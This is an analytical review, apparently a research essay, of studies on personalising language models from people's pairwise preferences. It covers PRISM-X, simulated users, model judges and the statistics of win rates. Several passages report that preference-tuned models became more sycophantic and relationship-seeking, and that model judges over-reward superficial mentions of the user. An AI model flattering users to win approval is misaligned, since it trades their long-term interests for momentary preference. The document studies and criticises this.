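Win rates estimated from the rankings can be compared with those in other studies. In rounds without technical errors, the fitted chance that a participant would rank the individual model above the generic one was 59%, compared with 58% for the pooled model. The individual model would beat the pooled model only 51% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 53%. Without the pooled model in the comparison, personalisation might have appeared to account for all nine percentage points above an even split, but the pooled model achieved eight of them without any information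 about the individual.

With 530 people and four rounds each, the study was large enough to detect a substantial individual benefit if this method had produced one, so a small sample can't explain the narrow gap. The rough estimate of 57% for FSPO against its own pooled model is above the top of the interval, though FSPO adapts to people differently.

The comparison isn't a perfect control, because the individual model's training rule also differs from ordinary DPO. Running the individual model with a stranger's embedding as well would avoid this problem. The PReF study also lacked this kind of control.

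### Technical errors and the 1.46 points

Generation errors affected about 6.7% of conversations, and the pooled model had more of them than the others. Participants who saw an error message instead of a first reply rated that model about 56 points lower. The researchers estimated how much errors lowered ratings and adjusted for this, which gave the figure of 1.46.

Other ways of handling the errors give different gaps between the individual and pooled models:

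| Treatment of errors | Individual model's lead over the pooled model |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 4.0 points |
| Adjust for early and late errors (main analysis) | 1.5 points |
| Drop conversations with errors | 0.9 points |
| Drop rounds with errors | 0.7 points |
| Drop participants who had any errors | 0.4 points |

The standard error is about 0.7 points, so none of the last three leads is clearly different from zero. The researchers say that their main findings are robust to the treatment of errors, which is true of the advantage of fine-tuning over the generic model but not of the small rating advantage for individual training.

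The first-reply choices are better evidence for that advantage. The 31.8% and 28.5% already exclude rounds in which a model failed to give a first reply, and dropping every round or participant with an error barely changes the ratio between the two models' odds. Among participants who picked one of these two replies, 53% picked the individual model's. There is probably a small individual benefit, but the difference is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction).

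### Longer replies won

All the models had the same word limit, but their first replies differed in length, averaging 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic one and 355 for the two fine-tuned models. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the preferred first reply by 1.57. The fine-tuned replies were 49 characters, or about eight words, longer than the generic ones, which would multiply the odds by about 1.25.

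The models probably learned this from the PRISM ratings. Kirk and colleagues had found in 2023 that longer replies scored higher, even though they limited replies to 50 words partly to stop length from influencing preferences.

The researchers repeated their analysis, adjusting for length. The table gives each fine-tuned model's advantage over the generic one before and after the adjustment. Odds of 1 mean no advantage.

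| Measure | Individual: before | Individual: after | Pooled: before | Pooled: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the preferred first reply | 1.46 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| Odds of ranking first | 1.70 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| Rating advantage, in points | 5.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.5 |

Length explains a good part of the preference for fine-tuned models and most of the prompted model's poor results in choices and rankings. The researchers suggest that the individual model's remaining advantage shows that individual training does more than lengthen the text. But the pooled model kept exactly the same advantage in the rankings and most of it in the ratings. Only the first-reply choices support the researchers' interpretation, because the pooled model's advantage almost disappeared there while the individual model's did not.

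Adjusting for length can also remove some of the effect of personalisation, because some people want fuller replies and a model that has learned this should write more for them. In the longer conversations, preference may also affect length, because people who like a model talk to it more and so get more text from it. The first replies avoid this second problem, since the models wrote them before participants could favour any model.

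### Flattery and friendliness

The researchers had GPT-5.4 score the models' conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement, flattery and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant behaving like a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant giving concrete detail suited to the user's situation. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking and 0.46 higher on specificity than the generic and prompted models.

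Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more specificity, sycophancy or relationship-seeking. With length and the other traits held constant, one extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

Multiplying these figures by the differences in trait scores gives a rough estimate of why the fine-tuned models were popular. They beat the other two models by about seven rating points on average. Specificity would account for 2.2 of these, length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. If these associations are causal, which the study can't establish, about a quarter of the improvement came from flattery and friendliness, and a larger share came from more useful or fuller replies. GPT-5.4 gave consistent scores when it graded the same conversations repeatedly,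 but that doesn't show that people would have called the same replies sycophantic.

PRISM already contained signs of such preferences. Kirk and colleagues found that replies scored higher if they ended with a question and lower if they included a disclaimer about being an AI without personal opinions. They also warned that people's preferences may conflict with their own interests, for example when participants want human-like models despite evidence of harm.

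The researchers' main concern about training on short evaluations is that it can strengthen traits that people reward in the moment but that may harm them over months of use. They cite evidence that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to behave prosocially, and that repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI can lead to emotional attachment. Their own experiment used two-minute conversations, so it couldn't measure such effects. But the concern applies to every study that treats the preferred output as the better one. If someone consistently chooses flattering answers, a model that accurately fits their preferences will flatter them more, and its higher win rate will be counted as a success.

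### Did people's preferences last?

Participants became much more experienced with AI between the two studies. In 2023, 5% used a language model daily and 19% had never used one. By 2025, 32% used one daily and 2% had never used one.

Their stated preferences changed much less. Participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their views. When invited to edit it, 47% did, changing 121 characters on average. The wish for personalised guidance was the only topic group that became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants' statements in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

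These results probably overstate the stability. People tend to agree with what they have written, and it would have been fairer to have them write a new statement before seeing the old one. Many of the statements were also about wanting qualities such as honesty, politeness or lack of bias, which few people would stop wanting.

Consistent stated preferences also don't guarantee consistent choices. People often reverse their choices between answers within days, and Chen found that their stated priorities poorly predict which texts they like. The success of the fine-tuned models shows that some preferences from 2023 still held in 2025, but the pooled model did almost as well, so these were mainly preferences that people share. The study offers much less evidence that individual differences in preference lasted for two years.

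Different measures of preference within a single session didn't always agree either. The model a participant rated highest also received their highest bid in 72% of rounds. The researchers also recorded which model participants wrote to first after the opening replies and how much they wrote to each. These behavioural signals matched the favourite from explicit judgments only 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks among four models.

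### People prefer to be asked

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI on usefulness, comfort and whether the method left them in control. Two were active, meaning that the user deliberately provides the information. The other four were passive. I.e. the system would draw on data about the user without asking for a judgment each time. The average scores out of 100, calculated from the published model, were:

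| Source of information | Type | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | active | 76 |
| Ratings of outputs | active | 73 |
| Full chat history | passive | 64 |
| Demographics | passive | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | passive | 50 |
| Physical reactions recorded by a camera | passive | 36 |

The averages were 74 for active methods and 53 for passive ones. The gap depends on which passive methods the survey included, and would shrink from about 22 points to 16 without the camera. Ratings and chat history differ by only nine points, and this comparison is more practical because assistants can already use past conversations. Participants thought chat history would be nearly as useful as written instructions but objected to it more over control and comfort.

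This supports asking people for their preferences, including through pairwise comparisons, although the survey described ratings and rankings rather than comparisons specifically. Participants had also just spent most of an hour giving such judgments for pay. That they found the method acceptable does not show that they would be willing to answer a dozen questions before an assistant becomes useful.

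### A small model, few choices and returning volunteers

The gap between individual and pooled training may be narrow partly because the individual model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is small by current standards. A stronger model might make better use of the same information about a person. The 50-word limit may also have narrowed the gap, since it left little room for responses to differ in depth or structure, and someone who wanted a thorough explanation couldn't get one from any of the four models.

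Each person's ten weights were learned from a few dozen pairs at most, each used only once in training. Many of those pairs may also have revealed little about individual taste, because the opening replies came from 21 models of very different quality and some were refusals, which people generally disliked. Choosing a helpful reply over a refusal mostly reflects a preference that everyone shares. Comparisons selected to bring out differences between people, as in PReF or the interface study, might give the individual model a larger advantage from the same number of choices.

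As another explanation, the researchers suggest that the pooled model may already have adapted to people through their topics. If someone returned in 2025 with the same interests and way of writing as in 2023, their messages could lead the pooled model towards the style that they and similar users had preferred. The comparison would then underestimate how much personal taste matters, but still correctly show how little the embedding added.

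Of the original participants, 35% took part again. They were somewhat older than the full PRISM group (15% were aged 18 to 24, compared with 20%), and most had a university degree. All spoke English and were still doing paid studies on Prolific two years later. This selection could skew the survey of attitudes, because people willing to return to a study about their preferences may be unusually happy to be asked about them. It matters less for the comparison between models, because every participant judged all four.

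## Simulated users compared with real participants

*PRISM-X* also repeated its whole experiment with GPT-4o in place of each participant. Most developers of personalisation methods use simulated users to train a method, as with PReF and FSPO, or to test it. *PRISM-X* has real and simulated answers for the same people, tasks and models, so it can show how well a simulated user predicts the person it is meant to represent.

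### How a language model plays a user

PRISM-X had a language model read a description of a person and choose on that person's behalf, as in UserAlign's tests, but took its descriptions from real people's survey answers. GPT-4o received each participant's demographic details, account of their own values and 2023 statement about how an AI should behave. PRISM-X doesn't mention giving the model any of the participant's earlier ratings.

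Simulating users is cheaper than recruiting real participants. Paying the PRISM-X participants cost about £5,500, and testing a fifth model would mean paying much of that again. Simulated studies are also repeatable, because simulated users can judge the same outputs under ten different methods without getting tired or remembering their earlier choices.

Researchers also like simulation because they can know the user's "true" preference and check whether a method recovers it. Strictly, they know it only when the simulated user is a formula, such as a Bradley-Terry model with weights they chose. When a language model plays the user from a written description, they know what the description says but not how the model will apply it. If it says that the user likes jokes and short answers, the researchers can't tell in advance whether the model will pick a long funny answer or a short dull one.

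### The same experiment with GPT-4o

GPT-4o did the task in two ways. In the easier version, it read a participant's four conversations from one round and ranked the models on that person's behalf. In the harder version, it received the participant's instructions, such as an instruction to discuss something controversial, and held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them. The researchers compared its rankings with the participants' own in 1,855 rounds that had no technical errors.

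GPT-4o reproduced the overall result closely. The researchers fitted a Plackett-Luce model to each set of rankings to give every language model an overall score. GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.99 when it read the transcripts and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. Four models are few for a correlation, but the scores were also close in size. With its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the models in the same order as people did, with individual first, then pooled, generic and prompted. With the transcripts, it put the pooled model ahead of the individual one. People preferred the individual model so slightly that this is hardly a mistake, but that comparison matters most for personalisation.

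To measure how well GPT-4o predicted each person, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Suppose Maya ranks four models A, B, C, D, and her simulated version ranks them B, A, D, C. Four models form six pairs. The two rankings agree on four of them (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) and disagree on two (A–B and C–D), so

tau = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random rankings. The table also converts tau into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties.

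| Compared with the participant's ranking | Mean tau | Pairs in the same order | Favourite identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The last row is the researchers' estimate of how consistent people are. They turned each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had just given. This is a demanding standard for a simulator, because people gave both answers within minutes and could remember the first. Their answers would probably match less well a week later, so GPT-4o may be closer to the achievable limit than it appears in the table. It would still be far from that limit, since 56% is barely better than chance.

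In a third version, GPT-4o started with the participant's real opening message and continued the conversation by itself. It still identified the favourite only about 32% of the time, so its choice of topics was probably not the main reason for its poor predictions.

### Right about the average, wrong about the person

A simulator can reproduce a group's overall preferences while often mispredicting individuals. Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. A simulator that assigns A to 60 of them at random and B to the rest reproduces the split exactly, but on average it matches only 52 people's choices (60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4). Its mistakes about people who prefer A cancel out its mistakes about people who prefer B. Predicting A for everyone would match 60 people's choices but give a split of 100 to 0.

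Something similar seems to have happened in PRISM-X. The published odds imply that participants ranked the individual model first in about 33% of error-free rounds. Always guessing that model, with no knowledge of the participant, would therefore have identified the favourite about as often as GPT-4o did after holding its own conversations.

GPT-4o did about seven percentage points better than this when it was given the transcripts, but the improvement may not have come from understanding the participant's taste. One of the four conversations may have been better by almost anyone's standards, or the participant may have sounded annoyed in another. The researchers could have checked by giving GPT-4o the same transcripts with a stranger's profile. If its predictions had been equally good, that would have shown that the participant's own profile didn't help.

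Part of the error came from the order in which GPT-4o saw the models. With four models on screen, participants ranked the one in any given position first between 23% and 29% of the time, close to the 25% expected if position didn't matter. GPT-4o ranked the first transcript best in 33.8% of rounds and the last in 15.0%. When it ranked its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%, even though the researchers had instructed it to ignore the order. They shuffled the order in every round, so each model benefited about equally and the overall ranking barely changed. But in any one round, the bias could easily push the participant's real favourite out of first place.

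GPT-4o's choices also matched many of people's general preferences, favouring longer, more specific and more sycophantic conversations about as strongly as people did. That is enough to predict which model most people will like, which may be all a developer needs when releasing one model for everyone.

Personalisation is about how someone differs from other people. Suppose Anna likes blunt replies and most people like warm ones. If the simulated Anna answers like most people, a method that has correctly learned the real Anna's taste will score worse than one that ignores it. Adding thousands more simulated users would make the average score more precise, but it wouldn't correct the simulated Anna's answers.

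*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found the same weakness in a different task. The researchers tested whether four language-model judges could predict if real users had liked parts of personalised research reports. They paired each disliked output with two liked ones, so always guessing "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the judges did better than this baseline.

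The PRISM-X researchers call their simulator relatively naive and don't consider it the best possible. It also uses GPT-4o, which is an old model. A newer one might do better, but *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a test of 45 models in which even strong ones were not consistently reliable at simulating groups of people. Better information about the person may help more. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) argues that a simulator should learn from someone's earlier judgments and from a record of how they reached them, because a simulator can match the consensus without faithfully simulating any individual. This seems more promising than a short profile, since what people say they want is a poor guide to what they choose.

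### Simulated people talk about different things

When GPT-4o started the conversations, it often chose general policy debates, such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Only the real participants raised certain topics, including abortion, Israel–Palestine, immigration to the UK and recent news. The researchers suggest that safety training makes GPT-4o less likely to raise sensitive subjects, and recent events are missing from its training data. The messages it wrote on behalf of different people were also much more alike than the messages those people wrote themselves. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where the real conversations varied most.

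The simulated users were also more agreeable than the real participants. GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages for sycophancy towards the assistant, and the average was 3.4 out of 10 for simulated users and 1.2 for people. Average naturalness was 2.3 for simulated users and 7.3 for people, who often wrote in short, ungrammatical fragments.

As a result, the tested models were more opinionated (by 1.25 points), more specific (0.85) and more sycophantic (0.41) with simulated users than with people. The fine-tuned models tended to respond to a more sycophantic message with a more sycophantic reply when the user was real, but with a less sycophantic one when the user was simulated. Both effects were small, but a developer who tested only with simulated users could miss how flattery builds up between a person and an assistant.

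### Judges that like personalisation too much

Language models also replace people as judges of personalised answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compares their judgments with people's at three stages: inferring facts about users from their past conversations, deciding which facts matter for a new question, and writing an answer that uses them. The data include 550 real conversations from 50 people, and three paid annotators judged the results.

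Real conversations were harder to learn from than invented ones, and the annotators considered an additional 22% of the extracted facts problematic. A typical mistake was inferring from one translation request that the user was learning French. The language models also marked too many facts as relevant to the new question, 40–60% compared with about 20% for each annotator.

The five models agreed more with one another about relevance (an average kappa of 0.60) than with the annotators (0.30). Checking one model's judgment against a second model's can therefore give false confidence.

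For the last stage, the same five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote a generic and a personalised answer to each question. They used only facts that most annotators had judged relevant, so irrelevant facts can't explain a poor result. The annotators compared the two answers on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the personalised one. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one.

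The annotators' average rating was 3.18, so they saw a small benefit overall. All five models gave higher average ratings when they judged the answers, from 3.41 for Gemma 4 to 4.02 for Llama 3.3. Some models seem to rate an answer higher just for mentioning the user, for example by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". Such phrases had little effect on the annotators' ratings. Models that wrote them more often also tended to reward them more as judges (a correlation of 0.90, though from only five models). A company that used the same model to write and judge its personalised answers could easily mistake the higher scores these phrases earn for better personalisation.

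These ratings came from annotators, not from the people whose conversations the researchers used. The annotators read a list of facts about a stranger and judged which answer they would prefer given each fact. In a sense they were simulating users too, and the users themselves might have disagreed with both the annotators and the models. The annotators didn't agree much with each other, with a correlation of 0.325. At that level of agreement, we would expect a fourth annotator's ratings to correlate at only about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best three models reached 0.31 to 0.38. The study is therefore good evidence that model judges are too generous, but weaker evidence that the best of them are much worse than a human outsider at telling which answers are better personalised.

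### A tutoring benchmark with hidden students

Simulation is more useful for comparing learning methods under controlled conditions. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduced TutorDuel, a tutoring benchmark in which simulated students arrive one after another and ask 24 questions each. For every question, a program picks two of six teaching styles, and the student chooses between the resulting answers. The styles are rigorous proof, worked examples, guiding questions, analogy, a concise cheat sheet and patient step-by-step coaching.

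GPT-6 Luna simulates the students using profiles that the program can't see. One student is a software engineer who distrusts arguments without a numerical result. Another is a confused first-year who needs to be asked for the next line before anyone writes it.

A win rate at the end of the session would ignore the bad answers that a student had to read along the way. The benchmark therefore measures regret, which is how much worse the two displayed answers were than the best one available. With U for an answer's value to the student:

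regret = 2 × U(best answer) − U(first answer shown) − U(second answer shown)

Suppose the best three answers are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6. A program that shows the second and third has a regret of 2 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.5. Even a perfect program must show two different answers, so its regret is at least 0.1. The avoidable part of the first program's regret is therefore 0.4.

Calculating regret requires a value for every answer, including those the student never sees. So Luna judged all 15 pairs of styles for every question, and the researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. A real student would have to make 360 comparisons to provide the same data for one session. Luna judged each pair in both orders and with the labels swapped, four times each way, to reduce position bias.

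The regret is exact only relative to those fitted scores, which come from the same simulated choices the program learns from. The researchers built a separate simulator in which each user is a formula, so that the true values are known.

The researchers tested all methods with the same students, questions and random draws, so a student shown the same pair under two methods makes the same choice. They also stored the choices, so anyone can rerun the experiment without calling a language model. The interface study similarly replayed its participants' stored labels.

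The researchers used simulated students to test CODuel, their program that uses what it learned about earlier students as a starting point for each new one. It removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret from choosing pairs at random, compared with 27% to 30% for a version that learned about each student from scratch. CODuel also had the lowest regret of the tested methods when a different model simulated the students.

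They then shuffled the styles separately for each student, so that a preference for proofs in one student might become a preference for analogies in the next. Data from earlier students was then no longer useful for learning what later ones preferred, and CODuel did about as well as the version that didn't use it. This is a valuable check because it tests whether sharing information does harm when people have little in common. It requires simulated students, since researchers can't rearrange real students' preferences.

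As a check on Luna, two of the authors read the profiles and judged 204 of the comparisons. Luna's choices matched one author's 74% of the time and the other's 73%, while the two authors matched each other 70% of the time. This suggests that Luna interprets a profile about as well as another reader would. However, one of the two authors had written the profiles, and the result doesn't show that a real software engineer would make the same choices. Puech and colleagues therefore present the benchmark as a way to test learning algorithms, not as evidence of what students prefer.

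### Which conclusions still need people

A method that can't learn a perfectly consistent simulated user's preferences is unlikely to learn a real person's, so simulation is a good way to rule out bad methods without recruiting participants. Simulation can also show which of two methods is better. For example, in work by Pădurean and colleagues, UserAlign beat random-pair learning with both simulated users and real people. But the size of an advantage is much less likely to carry over to real people, because simulated users can be far more consistent and differ from each other only as much as their designers decide.

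Only real participants can show whether people prefer the personalised output to a good baseline, and by how much. They are also needed to find out whether people's tastes differ enough to be worth learning, whether those tastes last, and whether anyone would answer a dozen questions without being paid. Even a perfect simulation of someone's choices wouldn't show whether those choices are good for them. In tutoring, the style a student prefers may not be the one they learn most from, and Puech and colleagues measured neither satisfaction nor learning.

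Researchers using simulated users to evaluate personalisation should first test them against real choices made by the people being simulated. A useful simulator should predict a person's choices better than the majority's choice does, and better with that person's profile than with someone else's. A few dozen comparisons each from a moderate number of people would be enough for a first test.

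## How the design choices change what a win rate shows

Seven studies tested estimates of personal preferences against real participants' later choices. The table leaves out Ou and colleagues' experiment on answer formats, which had no evaluation comparisons.

| Study | People | Training comparisons | Held out from the estimate | Compared with | How people answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
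| UserAlign | 960 | 10 (text) or 20 (images), active or random | The final pair, but not the question | GPT-4o or GPT-Image-1 at zero temperature | Choice of two | Won 86% (text) and 82% (images) among people choosing for themselves |
| PReF | 28 | 15, active | Questions and answers | GPT-4o | Choice of two, or neither | Won 67% |
| FSPO | 50 | 9, the same pairs whatever people answered | Questions and answers | Llama 3.2 3B, before and after supervised fine-tuning | Choice of two | Won 68% and 72% |
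| Generated interfaces | 12 | 8, active | Screen descriptions | GPT-5.2 with and without the user's own description | Comparison of two screens | Won 60%, averaged over three opponents |
| CUPID | 51 | Active, until the rounds or budget ran out | Prompts | Another adaptive system | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Text quality: won 41%, lost 39% |
| OPEN | 255 in six groups | As many as fitted into five minutes, active in some groups | Pairs of articles | Other kinds of question | Choice of two | Largest accumulated gain in prediction accuracy |
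| PRISM-X | 530 | A few dozen pairs at most, from 2023 ratings | Conversations | Generic, pooled and prompted models | Choice of four, rankings and ratings | First reply won 59% against generic and 53% against pooled |

### How far each test reaches

UserAlign's test is closest to the training comparisons because participants judge a new pair of answers to the question they have just been working on. PReF, FSPO, CUPID, OPEN and the interface study test the estimated preferences on new questions, prompts, articles or screens, but only minutes later. PRISM-X tests people in new conversations almost two years after they gave their ratings.

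PRISM-X covers the longest period, but only for people whose ratings had helped train the model. PReF and FSPO worked for people who had contributed no training data, but were tested only within one sitting. None of the seven studies tested a new user at a later date, a case that an assistant that remembers its users would have to handle.

A "new question" can also differ a little or a lot from the questions used to infer a person's preferences. Singh and colleagues deliberately limited FSPO to recommendation-style questions, such as those about travel, and left out questions about values. Someone's choices between weekend plans probably reveal more about their holiday preferences than about how they want an assistant to discuss religion.

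A poor result is hard to interpret when the test takes place long after the original ratings. The individual model in *PRISM-X* barely beat the pooled one, perhaps because people's tastes had changed since 2023 or because the ratings never revealed much about individual taste. A test right after the original ratings could have distinguished between these explanations.

### Why the win rates can't be ranked

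A win rate depends on the baseline, so the table's figures of 86% for UserAlign and 67% for PReF don't show that UserAlign personalises better. In PRISM-X, counting only the people who chose the first reply of either of the two models being compared, the individual model wins 53% of the time against the pooled model, 59% against the generic one and 64% against the prompted one. The people and the replies are the same each time, so the whole 11-point range comes from the choice of baseline.

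A baseline described the same way can also be stronger in one task than in another. In simulations by Pădurean and colleagues, a random answer from the pool beat the zero-temperature baseline 41% of the time for images, 54% for dinner and 59% for travel. So a program could reach a 59% win rate on travel questions without learning anything about the user's preferences.

The win rate also depends on who judges. In a simulation by Shenfeld and colleagues, GPT-4o played PRISM participants and, 62% of the time, chose answers written with those participants' own instructions in the prompt. When real PRISM participants returned for PRISM-X, they chose the prompted model's first reply over the generic model's 45% of the time. The models and prompts also differed, so the judge may not explain the whole gap, but it would be unsafe to rank the two figures together.

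Other differences change win rates even when programs infer their users' preferences equally well. A program that picks the best of 20 answers has an advantage over one that writes a single answer. If ties count as half-wins, letting people declare them moves the rate towards 50%. Ranking the methods would require one study that runs all of them with the same people, questions, model and baseline.

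### Which baseline answers which question

| Baseline | Question it answers | Human studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic output | Do people prefer the result to what they would get anyway? | UserAlign, PReF, FSPO, interfaces, PRISM-X |
| Random candidate | Did choosing from the pool help, or was the whole pool better? | UserAlign |
| Random-pair learning | Did active selection help? | UserAlign |
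| Output based on the user's own description | Do comparisons add anything to simply asking? | Interfaces, and PRISM-X in part |
| Pooled-preference model | Did this person's own choices help? | PRISM-X |
| Output made for another person | Does the result suit this person better than it suits a stranger? | None |

A study with several baselines can divide a gain into parts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two outputs' scores is the log-odds of the win rate, ln(p / (1 − p)). Among people choosing dinner suggestions for themselves, the log-odds against the baseline were −0.25 for a random candidate, 1.19 for random-pair learning and 1.80 for UserAlign. UserAlign gained 2.05 over a random candidate. Learning from random pairs accounted for 1.44 of this, or 70%, and active selection added 0.61, with a standard error of 0.34. This calculation is rough because it treats all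 participants as one average person, but it shows that most of the benefit came from asking people to compare outputs, even in random pairs.

The last two baselines in the table are easy to confuse. Suppose that, by Anna's standards, the generic answer scores 0, an answer made for Ben 0.3, the pooled model's answer 0.8 and the answer made for her 1.0. The answer made for her would beat the generic one 73% of the time, Ben's 67% and the pooled model's 55%. A clear win over Ben's answer can therefore occur even when collecting Anna's comparisons gives only a small improvement over the pooled model.

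CUPID's baseline fits none of these rows, because Nguyen and colleagues compared two systems that both adapt to the user.

### Several answers from one person

Fifteen answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from 15 people, because someone who likes the personalised style on one question will probably like it on the next. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than different people's, and 1 if each person always answers the same way. With n people, m answers each and a win rate of p:

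standard error = √[ p(1 − p) / (n × m) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) ]

PReF's 28 participants gave roughly 420 answers. If these were independent, the standard error would be 2.3 percentage points and the 95% interval would be 67% plus or minus 4.5 points. The published interval is plus or minus 9.6 points, about twice as wide. The formula gives that width if ρ is 0.25, in which case the 420 answers give the same precision as about 92 independent ones.

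The published interval can also be used to estimate how much participants differed, if the researchers calculated it from the spread between people, as its width suggests. Individual win rates would then have a standard deviation of about 26 points. Chance variation over 15 answers would by itself produce a standard deviation of 12 points, and removing it leaves about 23 (since 26² − 12² ≈ 23²). On this estimate, someone one standard deviation above the 67% average would prefer the personalised answer 90% of the time and someone one below would prefer it 44% of the time, so the average describes neither of them well.

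Asking more questions would hardly have made PReF's result more precise. Even with unlimited questions, 28 people would give an interval of plus or minus 8.8 points. Doubling the number of people to 56 would give an interval of plus or minus 6.8 points.

The standard error can also be too small when people share questions. In UserAlign, each participant gave one answer per result, so the simple formula doesn't need to correct for repeated answers from the same person. But each group of 120 participants shared ten questions, so about 12 people answered each one. If answers to the same question had a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error for dinner suggestions would rise from 3.2 points to 4.0. In the interface study, resampling the participants made the preference program look almost certain to beat GPT-5.2's picks, but it won on only 12 of 20 screen descriptions. Researchers who want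 to generalise to new people and new questions need to resample both.

PRISM-X accounts for repeated answers from the same person by using clustered standard errors for choices and a separate baseline for each participant's ratings. CUPID's quality ratings don't need this adjustment because each participant makes only one comparison of two final models.

### Do FSPO's figures fit 50 people and 11 questions?

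Singh and colleagues report win rates of 68.2 ± 1.93% against the base model and 72.3 ± 1.34% against the fine-tuned one. They also give a p-value of 5.65 × 10⁻⁹ from a one-sided binomial test, which treats every answer as independent. If all 50 people judged 11 questions against each baseline, there would be 550 answers per baseline. Working backwards from the published figures gives quite different numbers:

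| Published figure | Independent answers it implies |
|---|---|
| ±1.93 as a standard error | about 580 |
| ±1.34 as a standard error | about 1,120 |
| The p-value, if it belongs to 68.2% | about 245 |
| The p-value, if it belongs to 72.3% | about 160 |

Of the two margins, only ±1.93 is close to what 550 answers would give, and only if it is a standard error. If the two margins were 95% intervals, they would require more than 2,000 and more than 4,000 answers. A win rate of 68.2% over 550 answers would also give a much smaller p-value, below 10⁻¹⁷.

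A win rate of 72.3% isn't possible with 550 answers, because 397 wins would give 72.2% and 398 would give 72.4%. Some answers may be missing, or fewer people may have judged that baseline. The published figures don't show the reason, how many people saw each baseline, or whether either margin accounts for repeated answers.

People very likely did prefer FSPO's responses to the base model's, but the win rate is much less precise than the published margin suggests. If FSPO's participants varied as much as PReF's, 50 people with 11 answers each would give a 95% interval of about 61% to 75% for the win rate against the base model. Even with 25 people, the interval would run from about 58% to 79%.

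### Better predictions don't guarantee better answers

A program can predict most choices correctly and still select a bad answer. A pool of 20 answers forms 190 pairs. If a program ranks the answers perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, it gets only the 19 pairs containing that answer wrong. Its accuracy is 90%, but it selects the worst answer. A program that puts the best answer first and orders the other 19 at random would be right only about 55% of the time, but it would select the user's favourite.

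*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* examines a related problem in programs that write new answers. It uses reward-guided decoding, in which a personal scoring model influences every word. For each of the most probable next words:

score = log-probability under the language model + λ × personal score

The word with the highest score comes next, and λ sets how much the personal score counts. The researchers had each scoring model predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person preferred. They then checked whether the combined score, the one that would actually guide the writing, also favoured the preferred summary. These are some of the results with the largest language model in that test, which had 1.7 billion parameters:

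| Method | Accuracy of the scoring model | Accuracy of the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 83% | 81% |
| A separate small model per user | 77% | 55% |
| VPL | 69% | 61% |
| PReF | 65% | 50% |
| Language model without a personal score | – | 65% |

LoRE, which mixes shared scoring functions as PReF does, kept nearly all of its accuracy. The separate models for each user predicted choices better than VPL but were worse at guiding the language model. Most of the personal scores made the ranking worse than using no personal scores.

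The rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy across methods was only 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Eight methods had both figures, which is too few to measure a correlation well. The individual reversals are stronger evidence that prediction accuracy is a poor way to choose a method.

Ranking two existing texts is a different task from writing a good one, so the researchers built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark in which a program reads the abstract of a scientific paper and writes a title for it. They compared each title with the one the paper's author chose. Methods whose accuracy in predicting preferences differed by 20 percentage points produced titles of almost identical quality. With a language model of seven billion parameters, putting relevant examples of the author's preferences in the prompt scored about three points higher than the best personal scoring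 model on a measure of shared words.

These results are good evidence against assuming that accurate predictions lead to good writing, but nobody asked the authors which titles they liked, and someone may prefer a generated title that shares few words with their own. The results also apply less directly to UserAlign, the interface study and PReF's human study, which all scored finished outputs and picked one. The 50% for PReF in the table is for a use that its 28 volunteers did not see.

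A human study can include both tests with little effort, and together they help explain a failure. If the program predicts someone's choices well but its answers don't win, the problem is probably in the pool or the writing. If it can't predict the choices either, the estimate is the first thing to fix.

### Disagreeing with others and with oneself

Personalisation can only help if people differ from one another and are reasonably consistent themselves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured disagreement in three datasets that researchers use to test personalisation methods:

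| Dataset | Who made the choices | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% differ from the majority | How often each user matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated users with opposing preferences | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight scoring models acting as users | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | Five human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The human annotators, who compared summaries of Reddit posts, disagreed with each other much less than the simulated users in P-SOUPS did. A method that does well on P-SOUPS may therefore add little for real people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because judging a summary depends less on taste than judging a dinner suggestion does.

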